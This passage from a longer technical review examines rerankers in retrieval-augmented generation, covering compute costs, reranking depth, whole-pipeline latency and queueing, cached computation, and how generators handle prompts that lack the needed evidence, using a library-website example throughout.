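Here n is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, h and f the widths of two parts of each layer, and r a ratio that describes the attention step. The n² term comes from comparing every token with every other. For Qwen3-Reranker-4B, it adds about 1% at 500 tokens and 17% at 8,900, so the simple formula is accurate enough for passages but gives too low a figure for whole documents.

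Measured times are longer than these estimates, which are best treated as lower limits. In tests by Hong and colleagues, LAMAR-600m, a cross-encoder with 560 million parameters, scored 68 pairs a second on an Nvidia A6000. At that rate 100 candidates take 1.5 seconds, three times the estimate for a model of its size, though the A6000 is slower than the A100. The small cross-encoder in *RAGMark* took just under 2 milliseconds per extra passage, so 100 candidates would take about 0.2 seconds. Small models in particular tend to leave much of a processor idle.

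For a language model of 8 billion parameters, the choice of prompt matters as much as the choice of hardware:

| Method | Model calls | Tokens processed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage per prompt | 100, in parallel | 50,000 | 6 s |
| Windows of 20 | 9, in sequence | 90,000 | 12 s, plus the time to write the rankings |
| Every pair | 4,950, in parallel | 4,950,000 | Over 10 minutes |

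None of these would fit a time limit of 100 milliseconds. They are practical only where users will wait several seconds or where the work can be spread over many processors.

### Larger rerankers

Hong and colleagues used 13 rerankers to reorder BM25's top 100 documents on 11 BEIR datasets. The table shows a selection of the results, with the computation per passage calculated from the paper's formula.

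| Reranker | Parameters | Trillion operations per passage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BM25 order) | None | None | 41.7 |
| gte-reranker-modernbert-base | 150 million | 0.07 | 53.2 |
| LAMAR-600m | 560 million | 0.28 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 600 million | 0.25 | 54.6 |
| mxbai-rerank-large-v2 | 1.5 billion | 0.84 | 47.2 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | 2.5 billion | 1.10 | 55.8 |
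| zerank-2-reranker | 4 billion | 1.84 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 4 billion | 2.12 | 58.0 |

The smallest reranker improved on BM25 by about 70% as much as the best reranker did, with a thirtieth of the computation. Size is also a poor guide to accuracy across developers, since zerank-2 scored lower than a model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

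Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, kept the training data the same. They trained cross-encoders of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100,000 MS MARCO questions and had each rerank BM25's top 100. To the four smaller sizes they fitted a curve that levels off:

score = a − b × N^(−c)

Here N is the number of parameters, a is the score at which the curve levels off, and c sets how quickly the curve approaches that score. The curve was then used to forecast the scores of the two larger models.

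| Training loss | Fitted ceiling a | Actual score, 400 million | Actual score, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| Listwise | 35.1 | 36.5 | 37.3 |
| Pairwise | 36.6 | 37.3 | 37.8 |

The forecasts were off by about one to two points, and Seetharaman and colleagues call them accurate and typically conservative. But every larger model scored above the upper limit that the curve had set for it. The errors are also bigger than the gain from increasing the model from 400 million to 1 billion parameters, which was less than one point. A second formula that also includes the amount of training mostly erred in the other direction, and overestimated the pointwise models' scores by about two points. A developer can learn from these formulas that improvement slows after about 150 million parameters, but they are too imprecise to show whether going from 400 million to 1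 billion is worth 2.5 times the computation on every question.

The choice of loss made a larger difference. A 400-million-parameter model with the pairwise loss scored 1.5 points higher than a billion-parameter model with the pointwise loss, and the loss doesn't affect the time per question. Training a small model for longer, instead of using a larger one, also keeps the reranker fast. With the same total training computation, a 68-million-parameter model outperformed a 400-million-parameter one under the pairwise loss, although the larger model did better under the listwise loss. These results all come from one family of models and web-search questions.

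### How many candidates to rerank

If a reranker is more accurate than the first stage, giving it more candidates should help, because they will include more relevant documents. Jacob and colleagues tested this with four commercial and open rerankers and three first-stage methods on eight datasets, including three from business settings. They increased the number of candidates past 5,000 and measured Recall@10, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten.

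| Result of reranking | Academic tests (60) | Business tests (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the first stage at some depth | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Beat it at some depth and never fell below it | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| Beat it at some depth but fell below it at the greatest depth | 53.3% | 44.4% |
| Did best at the greatest depth | 3.3% | 14.8% |

Rerankers sometimes placed texts unrelated to the query near the top. For a claim about children in Gabon with a rare syndrome, one reranker put fourth a text that began with a mouse model of bone-marrow cancer and went on to describe a dishwashing sink. The first stage had ranked that text below 4,600th. Jacob and colleagues call such results phantom hits. They also checked the rankings for relevant documents that lacked a label and concluded that these did not explain the losses.

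Even rare errors add up over a long list. Suppose a reranker scores 1 in 250 irrelevant passages higher than the gold passage. Among 100 candidates, there will usually be at most one such passage, so the gold passage stays near the top, but among 5,000 there will be about 20, enough to push it out of the top ten. Jacob and colleagues suspect this happens because rerankers are trained on few irrelevant passages, or negatives. In one pair of models, the embedding model was trained with 16,384 randomly chosen negatives and the reranker with four.

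List ranking with GPT-4o-mini did not have this problem. Its recall was higher than the cross-encoders' and kept improving up to 1,000 candidates, the most that Jacob and colleagues tried. The moving window may be one reason, because an irrelevant passage at the bottom of a list of 1,000 has to finish in the top half of 99 windows in a row to reach the top ten. But 99 calls in sequence take far too long for a waiting user, and Jacob and colleagues call the method impractical.

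Their largest depths are also unusual. Their stores had roughly 10,000 documents, so 5,000 candidates were about half of everything. Later studies tested more ordinary numbers, and their results depend on how good the reranker is compared with the first stage:

- In *BRIGHT+*, a cleaned-up version of the BRIGHT benchmark, its developers (2025) found that a small cross-encoder made little difference with 10 candidates and lowered the scores with 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, reranking 10, gave the best results.
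- Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, used SPLADE, a neural model that assigns weights to words, as a strong first stage for MS MARCO. The best depth for the cross-encoder MonoT5 averaged about 20.
- *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) reports that going from 50 to 100 candidates brought in only eight more known relevant pairs. The cost of scoring roughly doubled, and the changes in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.
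- *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) measured answers instead of rankings. They stopped improving, and sometimes got worse, beyond 30 candidates on one dataset and 40 on another. A possible cause is that this reranker's prompt became too long.
- *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) found the opposite with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Going from 10 to 100 candidates raised its score from about 33 to 40, with gains at every step.

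A large language model that reranks passages for difficult questions can make use of 100 candidates, while a small cross-encoder behind a good embedding model may do best with 20 to 50. The small cross-encoder also suits a short time limit, so the library loses little accuracy by scoring only 30 candidates, unless the first stage often ranks the gold passage below 30th. A designer can check this by measuring evidence recall at several depths.

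### Where reranking helps little or does harm

Reranking can't help much if the first stage misses the evidence. Mozafari and colleagues built a set of 7,401 questions whose passages contain only clues to the answer. For "Which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles?", a passage might mention a player from Argentina who won the World Cup and played for Barcelona, without naming Lionel Messi. The BGE retriever ranked a relevant passage first for 12.9% of questions and in its top 100 for 30.2%, so even a perfect reranker of those 100 passages couldn't exceed 30.2%. The rerankers they tested fell far short of that limit and brought limited gains, and further training on this kind of question gave inconsistent results.

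The way the passages were made may exaggerate the difficulty. Each question has five hints, and every selection and order of them is a separate passage, which makes 325 per question. Many differ only in sentence order, so a list of 100 candidates may contain few distinct texts. Ordinary passage stores also have duplicates, but seldom so many.

In *SciRet*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report that reranking lowered precision. They searched abstracts of Covid-19 papers with a combination of BM25 and embeddings, then reranked the results with a small cross-encoder trained on web searches. The share of the top five results labelled relevant fell from 0.600 to 0.404. They conclude that a reranker trained on web pages can fail on scientific text.

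The test by Apurba and colleagues can't support that conclusion. They had no human labels, so they counted the unreranked system's top three results as the relevant ones. This guaranteed that system a precision of 0.600 in the top five, the highest score any reranker could get. The drop therefore shows only that the reranker changed the order. The test also used only 15 questions, and its reported figures conflict. For the smallest store, the unreranked system has a precision of 1.000 in the top three in one place and a recall of 0.627 in another, although the two must be equal when there are three relevant documents. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are circular, but still present the drop as a finding about reranking.

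Hong and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for this subject. Their BEIR tests include TREC-COVID, which has human labels for the same kind of papers. On TREC-COVID, all 13 rerankers improved on BM25's score of 59.5, and most scored above 79. But BM25 is an easier baseline to beat than hybrid search, and most of the rerankers were much larger than the model in *SciRet*.

A better example of harm in the same tests is Touché-2020, a set of searches for arguments on disputed questions. BM25 scored 44.2 on it, and 12 of the 13 rerankers lowered the score, mostly to between 30 and 39. Incomplete labels may explain part of the drop, and so may the difference between a passage that answers a question and one that argues a case well.

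### Scoring fewer candidates in full

A cascade applies rerankers of increasing size to fewer and fewer candidates. By the compute formula, a 22-million-parameter cross-encoder could score 100 candidates in 0.02 seconds and pass the best 20 to an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model would take 1.3 seconds to score those 20, compared with 6.4 seconds for all 100. As in the first stage, the risk is that the larger model can't recover a passage the smaller one dropped.

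Early exit uses a similar approach inside one model. Developers add a scoring step after some of the earlier layers, and the model stops processing passages with clearly low scores. If it drops 70 of 100 candidates after a quarter of the layers, it does 30 + 70 × 0.25 = 47.5% of the work. The time saved is usually less than this suggests, because processors work most efficiently on large batches and the later layers process only 30 passages.

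A system can also choose how many candidates to rerank for each question. Huo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label passages for 1,000 MS MARCO questions and looked for the number of candidates that gave each question its best ranking. Reranking more candidates kept helping for some questions but soon made the ranking worse for others. If a system always knew the best number, the average score would rise by more than 7% with a fifth of the reranking. This gain is an upper bound because the best number is chosen in hindsight, and picking the best of up to 1,000 results for every question also favors results that scored well by chance.

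Huo and colleagues tried predicting the depth with 11 existing measures that use the first stage's results. Most saved little compared with reranking 1,000 candidates every time, but the best cut the average to 511 candidates without lowering accuracy. Their own predictor cut it to 331. However, it needs a language model to judge the first ten results of every question, and they count only the candidates saved, not the computation used for judging. If the judge had 8 billion parameters, ten judgements would take as much computation as scoring about 3,600 passages with a 22-million-parameter cross-encoder. The predictor can therefore save time only when the reranker is large. It also had an advantage in the test, because the same language model's labels determined both its prediction and its score.

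### Shortening what the model processes and writes

Shorter passages save time with any reranker because computation grows with the number of tokens. *EviRerank* (Li, Gaussier and colleagues, 2024) shortened long web documents before passing them to a 7-billion-parameter reranker. Its method cuts each document into blocks of up to 63 tokens and scores each block against the question, using a fast technique such as BM25. It keeps the best blocks until the scores fall below a set fraction of the top score, then adds a few blocks that are typical of the whole document. The shortened document has at most 600 tokens.

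| Input to the reranker | Time for 100 documents | Score on TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,096 tokens of the document | 50.7 s | 70.1 |
| First 600 tokens | 17.9 s | 69.2 |
| Selected blocks, up to 600 tokens | 9.0 to 11.8 s | 74.3 to 74.4 |

Ranking the selected blocks was faster and more accurate than ranking the full text. The middle row shows that shortening the text alone saved time but did not improve the ranking. Accuracy improved because the right blocks were chosen, probably because this removed irrelevant text from around the evidence.

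Li and colleagues also tried block selection with RankZephyr, a list ranker whose prompt holds 4,096 tokens. At 300 tokens per document, selection raised the score from 67.7 to 72.6. At 600 tokens, the scores with and without selection were both about 63. Only about six documents of that length fit into the prompt, which makes it harder to compare candidates. The savings will be smaller in most RAG systems, where passages often have 500 tokens or fewer to begin with.

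In *RenderRank*, Hong and colleagues shorten the input by turning each document into an image of its text, which a vision model converts into fewer tokens than the words would need. On BEIR, their 2.1-billion-parameter model processed 290 tokens per pair, compared with 347 to 450 for the text rerankers. It scored 56.0, two points below the 4-billion-parameter text model they used to train it, and handled 77 pairs a second. This speed assumes that the images are processed in advance. Otherwise, it falls to 37 pairs a second, which is slower than LAMAR, which scored 55.2 at 68 pairs a second. The method is more useful for long documents, where it halved the number of tokens and was 1.7 times as fast as the fastest text reranker. *DoPR* (2026) also prepares documents in advance, as compressed vectors, and kept 97.5% of the score of a small Llama reranker that processes the full text.

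With list ranking, writing the output also takes time. A model writes one token at a time and has to read all its parameters from memory for each. For 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes, which takes about 8 milliseconds at 2,000 gigabytes a second. Writing the order of 20 passages might take 80 tokens, so nine windows would add nearly six seconds. Single-token list ranking avoids this delay. Before a model writes its first identifier, it computes a probability for every identifier that could come first, and the program sorts the passages by these probabilities. By this estimate, the method would cut the total time by about a third for passages of 500 tokens and by about 70% for passages of 100.

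A reranker can also avoid writing out the order by taking scores from the model's attention step. In *RE3RANK* by Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), one model writes reasoning about the question and 50 candidates, and a second model scores each candidate by how much attention runs from the reasoning to that candidate's text. Averaged over nine question sets, the version with 4 billion parameters per model scored 82.2, compared with 70.3 for the first stage. ReasonRank, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons and then writes out the order, scored 78.3. Yan and colleagues also trained a version in the same way without the reasoning, and it scored 80.3, so the reasoning contributed about two points.

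Yan and colleagues report 0.81 seconds per question for this version and 0.26 for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters per model. They submitted 50 questions at once and divided the total time by 50, so the smallest version took about 13 seconds for the whole batch. These figures measure throughput, and a single user could wait much longer than 0.26 seconds because the model generates up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, one at a time.

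### Training rerankers on the generator's success

Most rerankers learn from relevance labels, but developers can also train them on the generator's own results. They give the generator one candidate at a time and record the probability P(a | q, pᵢ) that it assigns to the correct answer a. The target for each candidate is its share of the total:

targetᵢ = P(a | q, pᵢ) / Σⱼ P(a | q, pⱼ)

Suppose the library's generator gives "1 March 2024" a probability of 0.60 with the March notice in the prompt, and 0.01 with either the fee notice or the opening hours instead. The training targets for the three passages are then 0.97, 0.02 and 0.02. A person labelling by topic might have marked the fee notice as partly relevant, but this training teaches the reranker to score it as low as the opening hours.

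The method goes wrong when the generator can answer from memory, because every passage then appears equally useful. To avoid this, Mozafari and colleagues, who used generators to label their passages, removed from their test set any question that at least one of six models could answer without a passage. Their labels also depend on the choice of generator. They marked a passage as fully relevant if at least one of three models answered correctly from it, so a passage with the top label may be useless to the other two. Testing candidates one at a time also underrates two passages that answer the question only in combination.

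There is little evidence that training rerankers with feedback from the generator helps. In the closest controlled comparison, by Liu and colleagues, training an embedding model this way raised answer accuracy by less than one point. A similarly small gain is plausible for rerankers, since Mozafari and colleagues cite earlier work that found that ordinary relevance labels correlate strongly with whether a generator can answer from a passage.

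Ordinary labels can train an effective reranker. Yan and colleagues trained *RE3RANK* mostly on existing dataset labels, then used it to pick three passages from long conversations for a generator to answer from. Reranking raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 16 to 19 points over the first-stage order. Switching between three OpenAI generators changed F1 by at most about two points, so a reranker doesn't seem to need training for a particular generator.

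Generator feedback adds nothing to the time per question, and training with it takes a moderate amount of computing. Testing 50 candidates of 500 tokens for each of 100,000 questions with an 8-billion-parameter generator would take about 90 hours on one A100. That could be worthwhile for a large service that has questions with known answers and has already chosen a good reranker and depth. The library can improve its results with less computing by using a better pretrained reranker, since the models with under a billion parameters in Hong and colleagues' comparison differ by more than six points.

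## Timing measurements of whole pipelines

A reranker delays the start of generation, but if it removes passages, the generator has less to process. Only timing the whole pipeline can show which effect is larger. In *RAGMark*'s tests, generation took most of the time, and a small reranker saved more time than it used. In other studies, the search or the reranker was the bottleneck, usually because the passage store was far larger, the reranker scored more candidates, or many questions arrived at once.

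### A worked latency budget

*RAGMark* timed questions one at a time on its two A100 processors, which shared an exact index of the 9.2 million passages. The generators were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The reranker, a small cross-encoder, scored ten passages and kept three or five. The table adds up the average times in milliseconds. Time to first token is measured from when the generator receives the prompt.

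| Generator | Embedding and search | Reranking | Time to first token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, ten passages | 34 | None | 322 | 356 |
| 8 billion, reranked | 34 | 24 | 165 | 223 |
| 3 billion, ten passages | 34 | None | 170 | 204 |
| 3 billion, reranked | 34 | 24 | 93 | 151 |
| 1 billion, ten passages | 34 | None | 70 | 104 |
| 1 billion, reranked | 34 | 24 | 42 | 100 |

With the largest generator, the cross-encoder reranker takes 24 milliseconds and saves 157. Each passage in the prompt adds about 26 milliseconds to that generator's time to first token, whereas the reranker takes about 2 to score one. Removing one passage therefore makes up for the time spent scoring all ten. The generator takes longer per passage because the work each model does per token is proportional to its number of parameters, and the generator has hundreds of times as many. With the 1-billion-parameter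 generator, a passage adds only about 4 milliseconds, so the reranker has to remove six or seven before it saves any time.

Scoring a longer list of candidates can take more time than the shorter prompt saves. Scoring 100 candidates would take about 200 milliseconds, while the shorter prompt saves 157 milliseconds.

Reranking also cut the time the 8-billion-parameter model took to write the rest of its answer from 204 milliseconds to 128. The complete answer took 351 milliseconds instead of 560, and the main processor used half as much energy. *RAGMark* attributes the faster writing to a smaller KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the prompt that the model rereads for every new token. But the cache for a 3,000-token prompt takes up only about 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the model's parameters, so other causes, such as longer answers to longer prompts, may explain part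 of the difference.

A designer could get nearly all of this saving without a reranker. Sending the first five search results straight to the 8-billion-parameter generator takes 34 + 185 = 219 milliseconds, slightly less than the 223 with reranking. The reranker is therefore worth including only if it picks better passages than the first stage does, and *RAGMark* provides little evidence that it did. Its main quality score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Reranking changed ROUGE by less than 0.02, and the score had already levelled off at three passages. ROUGE, like other measures of similar wording, also hardly changes when an answer gives a wrong date.

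With only ten candidates, the reranker also could not recover a gold passage ranked 11th or lower, which is the usual reason for using a reranker. *RAGMark* ran its generators on general-purpose software instead of a specialised serving program. A faster server would process each passage in less time, so removing passages would save less.

### What moves the bottleneck

Generation also took most of the time for the text questions that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran in *RAGPerf*, a benchmark with 6.4 million Wikipedia articles. In batches of 64 questions, generation took 75% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model and 91% with a 72-billion-parameter one. The choice of vector database made little difference to the total time.

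The size of the store can change this. *RAGO* (Jiang, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) simulated a store of 64 billion passages, about 7,000 times as many as *RAGMark*'s. Even with each vector compressed to 96 bytes and only 0.1% of the vectors read per search, one question requires reading 6.1 gigabytes. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and short prompts, search took up to 86% of the hardware time.

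That figure doesn't mean that a user spends 86% of the wait on the search. By the simulation's own assumptions, one processor core on each of 16 servers could finish its share of a search in about 21 milliseconds. The difficulty is that the servers can read only so much memory per second, so a stream of questions uses up their capacity. Delay and capacity follow different rules:

delay = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_m

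throughput = min(QPS₁, QPS₂, …, QPS_m)

Here tᵢ is the time a request spends in stage i, and QPSᵢ is the number of questions per second the stage can handle. (*RAGO* prints "max" in the formula, but its text describes the minimum.) A fast search can therefore still limit how many users a system can serve.

Prompt length matters as much as store size. In the same simulation, search's share of the time fell from 86% to 31% when prompts grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens and answers from 128 to 512. Ten passages from *RAGMark*'s store would make a prompt of nearly 3,000 tokens, so search's share in ordinary RAG systems is closer to 31%. For questions about a newly uploaded long document, search took less than 1% of the time. The bottleneck was embedding the document, because the system could not do it in advance.

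Speed also depends on the type of index and whether it runs on a CPU or a GPU. In *RAGPerf*, the pipeline answered 0.69 questions a second with an exact index on the CPU and 1.68 to 1.81 with approximate ones. If the stages ran one after another, the exact search must have taken about 60% of the pipeline's time. Moving an approximate index to a GPU raised throughput by only about 4% and used memory that the generator needed. In *RAGMark*, a compressed cluster index handled a single question faster on the CPU (1.1 milliseconds) than on a GPU (3.9 milliseconds). With 12 questions at once, a similar index was faster on a GPU, taking 34 milliseconds compared with 56 on the CPU.

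A CPU index needs enough main memory, however. When Li and colleagues limited the server to 32 gigabytes, two databases had to read from disk, and their throughput fell to 15% and 38% of normal.

Frequent updates to the store also slow the search. Many databases put new passages in a separate list and scan all of it for each question until they rebuild the main index. With equal numbers of questions and updates, the average response time in *RAGPerf* rose from 7.0 to 10.7 seconds between rebuilds. Without the list, responses stayed at about 6.8 seconds, but searches couldn't find new passages. A visitor to the library might then be unable to find a notice posted that morning.

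When *RAGPerf* searched scanned pages instead of text, reranking took 28% to 87% of the time, mainly because of the database. Each reranking needed about 90 lookups to fetch complete documents, and one database handled many simultaneous lookups badly. Measurements of the model's time per candidate alone would not include this delay.

### Why averages mislead

*RAGMark*'s budget describes a user who has the server to themselves. If questions arrive at random and the server handles one at a time, some have to wait for earlier ones to finish. For a fixed processing time S, queueing theory gives

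average wait = ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the arrival rate multiplied by S, or the share of time the server is busy. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula to *RAGMark*'s times for a complete answer from the 8-billion-parameter generator.

| Questions per second | Average wait with ten passages (S = 0.560 s) | Average wait with reranking (S = 0.351 s) |
|---|---|---|
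| 0.5 | 0.11 s | 0.04 s |
| 1.0 | 0.36 s | 0.09 s |
| 1.5 | 1.47 s | 0.20 s |
| 2.0 | No limit | 0.41 s |
| 2.5 | No limit | 1.26 s |

When questions arrive at 1.5 a second, cutting 0.2 seconds of processing from each shortens the average wait by more than a second. Real servers process several questions together, which raises their capacity, but queues still grow steeply as the load approaches that capacity. The average also doesn't show the longer waits of users whose questions arrive just after a burst of others.

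In *Less can be More*, Cai (2026) measured such queues with a 3-billion-parameter generator and a cross-encoder on separate graphics processors. Questions arrived at random, whether or not the system had finished earlier ones. With 100 candidates per question, waiting for the reranker accounted for most of the 95th-percentile delay once questions arrived at one per second. With 50 candidates at the same load, most of the delay came from waiting for the generator. Even a cross-encoder with about a ninetieth of the generator's parameters became the bottleneck at 2.5 questions per second.

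Speeding up a stage that isn't the bottleneck does little to reduce the total delay. Cai also tried shortening the passages before generation, which reduced the generator's queue. But when the reranker was the bottleneck, questions still waited just as long for it, so the total delay barely improved.

Measuring tail latency requires timing each stage and testing the pipeline under load. An NVIDIA tool does both. It first sends requests and records the time spent on search, reranking and the first token, then sends many requests at once and reports the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. The percentiles of separate stages can't simply be added, because one request is seldom slow at every stage. If four stages are each independently slow on 5% of requests, about 1 request in 160,000 is slow at all four, while 19% are slow at one or more.

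### When the deadline passes

Giving each of those four stages a deadline at its own 95th percentile would therefore interrupt 19% of requests. A single deadline for everything before generation wastes less time, because a later stage can use any time an earlier one saves. If the library's search finishes 14 milliseconds early, the reranker can score about seven more candidates.

When time runs out, the system can skip the reranker, send fewer passages or stop the search early. In *RAGMark*'s set-up, a system that skipped the reranker to save 24 milliseconds and sent all ten passages to the generator would add 157 milliseconds to the time to first token. To avoid this delay, it must also cut the list to five, relying on the first stage's order. In the library example, that order put the March notice last.

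Stopping the search early saves little time when the search takes a few milliseconds, but it helps when a store is spread over many machines. In the earlier example with 100 machines, 63% of searches wait for a slow machine. If the system goes ahead once 97 machines have replied, fewer than 2% are delayed. But each search then leaves out up to three machines, so a gold passage stored on a single machine can be missed in up to about 3% of searches.

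The rule that Cai tested reduces the number of candidates before a deadline is missed. The system estimates how long the reranker and the generator would each need to clear their queues. If the reranker would need longer, it calculates

excess = passages reranked per second × (reranker's clearing time − generator's clearing time)

candidates = max(20, 100 − 8 × ⌊excess / 8⌋)

In the formula, 8 is the number of passages the reranker scores at once, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose 300 passages are waiting and the reranker scores 100 a second, so it needs 3 seconds, while the generator needs 2.5. The excess is 100 × 0.5 = 50 passages, which rounds down to 48, a multiple of 8, so the next question gets 100 − 48 = 52 candidates. At 1.8 questions a second, the rule gave each question about 50 to 60 candidates on average, and the 95th percentile of delay was far lower than with a fixed 100.

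Scoring fewer candidates can lose evidence. On HotpotQA, the five passages in the prompt contained all the evidence for 41.1% of questions when the reranker scored 100 candidates, but only 33.2% when it scored 20 chosen by an existing method that favours variety. A library website that scores fewer candidates when it is busy might therefore give a visitor a wrong date that it would have got right at a quieter time.

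Cai's own method for ordering the candidates appears to avoid this loss. It favours passages that cover new parts of the question and passages similar to others that score well. With 50 candidates, 62.4% of questions had complete evidence, and Cai argues from this that reranking fewer candidates can give better results.

The figures don't support that explanation well. With this method the share was 60.8% for 80 candidates and 60.3% for 20, so the number of candidates made almost no difference. A cross-encoder also scores each passage separately, so the order of the passages can't improve its scores. Most of the 20-point gain probably came from applying the same method again after reranking, which the paper allows. A test with 100 candidates and the second reordering would show whether it did. Cai also kept only HotpotQA questions whose evidence was all in the first 100 results, so the shares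 would be lower for ordinary questions.

### Choosing the amount of work for each question

Easy questions need less evidence than hard ones, so sending a fixed number of passages wastes time on some questions and leaves out evidence for others. *METIS* (Ray, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to estimate how many pieces of information each question needs. Asking which country a stadium is in needs one, while comparing a company's operating costs over three quarters needs at least three. For the operating costs question, the system then considers sending three to nine passages, up to three times the estimate.

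The final choice depends on how much GPU memory is free. *METIS* picks the largest suitable prompt that fits, because a bigger one would have to wait for memory. It can also have the generator summarise passages separately and then combine the summaries. This takes more computation, but the small pieces can start immediately. If nothing suitable fits, it sends as many passages as fit.

*METIS* answered 1.64 to 2.54 times as fast and handled 1.8 to 4.5 times as many questions as fixed settings of similar quality. The tests used four datasets with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens, and scored quality by word overlap with the correct answer. Ray and colleagues report that the extra model call takes about a tenth of the total answer time. That is worthwhile when a long prompt takes seconds, but a call to a large model could take longer than the library's entire 100 milliseconds for search and reranking.

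Predicting k from the search scores takes less computation. *SAGE* (Raza, Yang and Srinivasan, 2026) trained a small classifier to do this on the results of running each training question with nine values of k. The classifier takes less than a millisecond, but the preliminary search that supplies its scores takes about 300 milliseconds. On Natural Questions, it chose 9.8 passages on average, and 22% of answers matched the reference exactly, the same share as with a fixed k of ten.

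The reported gain from choosing k for each question is in speed, with the 95th percentile of request times falling from 4.8 seconds to 3.6. But the table that gives 4.8 seconds for ten passages also shows only 45% of those requests finishing within 5 seconds. If the 95th percentile were 4.8 seconds, about 95% would have finished by then. At least one of these figures is wrong, so the timings are weak evidence that choosing k for each question helped.

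Some systems skip the search for questions that the generator can answer alone. By *RAGMark*'s timings, this would cut the wait for the first token from 356 milliseconds to 64, plus the time needed to decide whether to search. The answer would have no passages to support it. A system could also choose a retriever for each question. The embedding models that Abdallah and colleagues timed took between 12 and 209 milliseconds per query, so sending easy questions to a fast one could save more time than tuning the index.

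### Overlapping search with generation

The search and the reranker can start on the next question while the generator works on the current one. In *RAGMark*'s reranked pipeline, the generator accounts for 293 of the 351 milliseconds per question. Handling one question at a time allows 2.8 questions a second. If the other stages had their own hardware and overlapped perfectly with the generator, the limit would be 3.4. This would shorten queues but not the processing time for each answer.

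Finding the best division of hardware is harder when a system has several models. *RAGO* searches for it automatically, deciding which stages share processors, how many each gets and how many requests to process together. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues achieved up to twice the throughput per processor and a 55% shorter time to first token, compared with systems adapted from ordinary language-model serving. *RAG-Stack* extends this search to include answer quality. Tuning quality on a fixed deployment can miss the best choice, because each combination of models and settings may need a different division of hardware. *RAG-Stack* therefore predicts the speed of each combination instead of deploying and timing them all.

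Overlapping the stages of a single request is harder, because the generator cannot process the passages until they have been retrieved. The main opportunity is in systems that search again while writing an answer, such as PipeRAG and TeleRAG, which *Harmonia* (2025) cites. TeleRAG's title describes its approach as "lookahead retrieval".

Running search and generation at the same time saves the most when the two take equally long. *RAGMark* timed a pipeline that searches twice and generates after each search. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the two rounds took about 1.6 seconds, of which the second search and its embedding took 34 milliseconds. Running them entirely during the first round of generation would save 2%. If search and generation took equally long, as they might with a much larger store, perfect overlap could halve the time. However, the system would have to guess the next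 query before the generator had finished the text that determines it, and a wrong guess could fetch the wrong passages.

### Reusing stored computation

A large reranker spends most of its time processing passages that don't change between questions. *HyperRAG* (An, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) stores the intermediate results for each passage, so the reranker only has to process the question.

Rerankers built from generative language models can compute a passage's intermediate results once and reuse them for any question, provided the passage comes first in the prompt. Reuse leaves the score unchanged because each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it. An ordinary cross-encoder can't do this, because its passage vectors depend on the question.

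The table shows how many questions were answered per second on eight A100 processors, with generation time included. The large reranker is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the smaller one is BGE-M3, an ordinary cross-encoder.

| Candidates and length | Smaller reranker | Large reranker | Large reranker with stored results | Gain from storing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 256 tokens | 165.3 | 51.2 | 78.8 | 1.5 times |
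| 20 of 256 tokens | 67.8 | 13.3 | 28.9 | 2.2 times |
| 5 of 512 tokens | 75.8 | 28.4 | 48.7 | 1.7 times |
| 20 of 512 tokens | 41.7 | 7.5 | 21.1 | 2.8 times |

An and colleagues describe the speedup as two to three times, but this holds only for the longer lists. The speedup grows with the length and number of passages because the reranker skips more work. The smaller reranker was still about twice as fast as the large one, but less accurate. With 20 candidates of 256 tokens, 26.8% of answers on Natural Questions matched the reference exactly when using the smaller reranker, compared with 30.0% when using the large one.

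An and colleagues estimate that the stored results for the MS MARCO documents would take up more than 40 terabytes, which they consider cheap next to eight A100s. At the 10 cents a gigabyte that Chen and colleagues give for solid-state drives, that much storage would cost about $4,000. The system must also read the results quickly enough, since the bottleneck moves from the processor to the drives and the connection between them. An and colleagues had already stored the results for every passage that the test questions would need, so the test avoided the likely delay of recomputing some of them while the user waits, which a system with less storage would have to do.

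Reusing results in the generator is harder because its prompt contains several passages. The intermediate results for the March notice depend on whether the fee notice comes before or after it, and storing results for every possible order is impractical. Combining results computed separately for each passage may change the generator's output unless the system recomputes some of them.

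## Controlled experiments in which the needed passage is missing

A search for the top five passages returns five whether or not the gold passage is among them. If the gold passage ranks sixth, or an approximate search misses it, a related passage takes its place, and nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing. The library's generator might then receive only the fee notice and the opening hours. It can abstain, give a date from memory or invent one. In a small test of prompts like this, models from 2024 abstained on 50% to 73% of questions. In a larger test of 27 models in 2026, the average abstention rate was 56%, with no sign that newer models do better.

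### When the passages are enough

Researchers who study this need to know which prompts lack the evidence. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, propose a definition:

A question Q and passages C have sufficient context if and only if Q has a plausible answer given the information in C.

An answer is "plausible" if it is of the right kind, such as a date for a question that begins with "when". A system can apply this definition while a user waits because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For the same reason, the misprinted notice with the date 1 January 2024 counts as sufficient context.

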